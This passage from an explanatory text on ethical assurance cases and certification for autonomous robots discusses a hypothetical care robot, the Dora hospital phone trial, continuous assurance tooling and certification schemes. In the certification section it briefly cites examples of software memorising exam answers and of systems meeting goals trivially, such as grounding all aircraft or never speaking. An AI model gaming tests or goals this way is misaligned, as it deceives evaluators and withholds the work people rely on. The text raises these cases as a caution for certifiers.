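4. Compare the three lists to decide whether the overall distribution is fair.

The table shows what the lists might contain for Ari.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
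|---|---|---|---|
| User | Fewer missed tablets | Double doses, loss of privacy | Finds it hard to ignore Ari |
| User's daughter | Less worry | May stop checking the tablets | None found |
| Visitors | None | Ari records them | Cannot consent before Ari sees them |
| Care workers | Fewer routine visits | Fewer paid hours | Must answer Ari's alerts |
| Manufacturer | Profit | Lawsuits | Not in direct contact |

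The comparison starts with a search for unacceptable combinations, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson's work on ethical risk. No group should bear only risks, anyone who runs a risk for minimal benefit should be compensated, and nobody's autonomy should be unduly limited. Ari fails this test for visitors, because they get nothing in return for being recorded. The manufacturer could fix this by making Ari delete images of visitors at once.

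Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that nobody should deploy a system if the team cannot remove such a combination. This assumption is very strict, since taken literally it would forbid a delivery van from driving past anyone who never orders anything, unless that person benefited in some other way.

The team then asks whether the system would reinforce existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service, which might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to some disabled people. An average risk, such as the 0.061 calculated for Ari, would not reveal this kind of unfairness.

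Finally, specialists and affected people try to agree on the distribution through "reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and propose changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In the taxi example, they might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and that human taxi drivers are retrained.

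Reaching agreement may be much harder than this suggests. If care workers oppose any loss of hours and the council will pay for Ari only if it saves money, they may never reach an equilibrium. The template would still show what they disagree about.

### The first trial of the template

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) first applied the template to a working system, Dora. British hospitals use this automated telephone service for routine conversations with patients, for example after cataract surgery. Dora has no body, so the study did not test how well the template works for physical robots.

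In four workshops, the researchers found good evidence that Dora was convenient for patients and saved hospitals money. In a review of 742 completed calls, 445 patients (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Patients who could not use Dora, such as those who did not speak English, might also benefit from the time it saved. The average wait for a follow-up in one cataract service fell from six weeks to a target of three to four.

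The effects on clinicians were less certain. If Dora takes the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner, while trainees lose a chance to practise. Individual clinicians have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but might still take the blame for its mistakes. Kaas and colleagues concluded that risks to clinicians had been assessed less thoroughly than risks to patients, hospitals and the developer.

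This finding was useful because a conventional safety assessment would probably have focused on patients. But no other group assessed Dora without the template, so it is unclear whether the template or simply a long discussion revealed these problems. The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes a project to develop ethical assurance cases further for uses that include mobile robots.

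### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes one version of a robot in one setting. Data collected while the robot is in use may show that an assumption has failed, but someone still has to revise the argument.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose automating part of this work. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down at a warning level and stops at a critical one. They built a software tool that works as follows:

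1. An engineer changes a property, such as one about the probability of entering a forbidden area, and saves the file.
2. The tool runs the model checker PRISM again.
3. It writes a new argument, with one sub-claim for each property and PRISM's result as the evidence.

This prevents copying mistakes and keeps the argument consistent with the latest proof. The robot's designers still have to decide what probability of entering a forbidden area is acceptable.

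The full proposal also covers robots in use. One kind of monitor would reopen a claim if sensor data contradicted an assumption, and another would reopen it if confidence in the claim fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan which new evidence to gather based on its cost and importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that works before deployment.

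If Ari's manufacturer used this approach, an update to the robot's face recognition could reopen the sub-claim about software. A computer might repeat the proof overnight, but it couldn't repeat the trial with 60 people. After several updates, the case might combine a proof from yesterday with a trial from three years ago, and look more current than it was. Putting a date and software version beside each piece of evidence would make the older evidence easy to spot.

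### Certification

A manufacturer can write its own assurance case, but certification, as Fisher and colleagues define it, is an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes basing certification decisions on an ethics assurance case.

Fisher and colleagues argue that existing regulations are poorly suited to autonomous systems because they assume human abilities and leave much to human interpretation. They suggest dividing a system's decisions into three layers. A "reactions" layer handles low-level control, a "rules" layer applies regulations, and a "principles" layer handles unexpected situations, including those where breaking a rule may be justified.

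To find out what to check, they recommend starting with how people qualify for the same work. For Ari, a regulator could ask:

- What does a care worker have to know or be able to do?
- What does everyone assume about care workers without testing it?
- Which laws apply, and when would it be right to break a rule?
- Which of the tools that care workers use assume human hands, eyes or common sense?

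Untested assumptions are likely to matter most in ethics. Fisher and colleagues point out that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Similarly, an examiner might never think to ask whether a care worker would read out a patient's diagnosis to the neighbours. A regulator would have to state explicitly that Ari must not do this.

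Examinations designed for people also need adapting for robots. A written test shows something about a person's understanding, but software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them, so Fisher and colleagues recommend testing it in realistic scenarios. They also want regulators to specify how much work a system must do, because otherwise an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, and Ari could keep every secret by never speaking.

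As of late 2026, there is no generally accepted way to certify that a robot is ethical. BS 8611 does not provide one, because nobody can claim compliance with it. The closest equivalent is CertifAIEd, a programme run by the IEEE, an international engineering association. Its assessors agree the scope with the developer, identify the ethical risks and relevant criteria, evaluate the evidence, and award a mark if the product meets the criteria. According to a City of Vienna official quoted by the IEEE, the city had a program certified.

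The IEEE acknowledges that there is "no generally accepted test or standard approach". Its description of product certification covers autonomous intelligent systems in general and does not mention robots. The IEEE says the programme's ethical framework covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A mark could therefore reassure a buyer about how Ari handles data, but would be weaker evidence about overtrust or emotional dependence.

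Robots also need checks that ordinary AI products do not. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give functional safety certification and safe physical contact with people as examples. They also say that organisations apply existing frameworks for trustworthy AI inconsistently. Farrell and colleagues still count producing adequate evidence for certification among the main challenges for autonomous systems.

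### Objections to assurance cases

A tidy argument can give people false confidence. In the BERT 2 study, the proof and the simulation both seemed to show that the robot keeps hold of an object when the person is not ready, but neither included a person who was not ready. An engineer could have cited both results in support of that claim, and a manager would have mistaken them for two strong pieces of evidence.

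Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Someone who followed the BERT 2 evidence back to its source could discover the gap, which would be harder if the manufacturer had simply announced that the robot was safe. Porter and colleagues also warn against treating their template as a checklist. But a written argument helps only if somebody looks for faults in it, and people who want to launch a product have little reason to. A company could pay an outsider to argue against the case.

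Manufacturers also choose which evidence to present. Suppose 5% of Ari's users would take a second tablet. A trial with 20 people would have a 36% chance of recording no second tablets. If the manufacturer ran three such trials and reported only the best, it would have a 74% chance of presenting a result with no second tablets.

Including manufacturers makes sense because they know the system best. Three of the Dora study's six authors worked for Dora's developer, and the study still reported unresolved problems for clinicians. Having manufacturers register each trial before it begins and report every result is a better safeguard than excluding them. Independent certification also helps if the certifier can demand evidence the manufacturer did not offer.

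The hardest problem to solve is the absence of the people a robot affects. Only the study's own researchers took part in the Dora workshops, though they planned to include a wider range of people later. Such absences are easy to overlook because "ethically acceptable" is defined by what people could reasonably reject, and a team may believe it can work that out without asking them.

The people who developed these methods want wider participation. RAIN quotes BS 8611's recommendation that designers identify ethical principles by "engaging with end users, specific stakeholders and the public". The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes building an ethical assurance case as a participatory process. In practice, participation may depend on who has the time and expertise. *Fair by design* (2024) presents free software that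 affected people can use to build such cases, but describes it as likely to interest mainly developers.

Inviting people to the discussion may not be enough, since a care worker may hesitate to contradict the council that employs her. Porter and colleagues recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful participants from dominating.

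Some affected people can't attend. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should consider the miners who extract a robot's raw materials and the future generations who will live with its environmental effects. Others would have to speak for them and might do it badly. A team can at least record which groups had no representative, so that a regulator knows whose interests to investigate.
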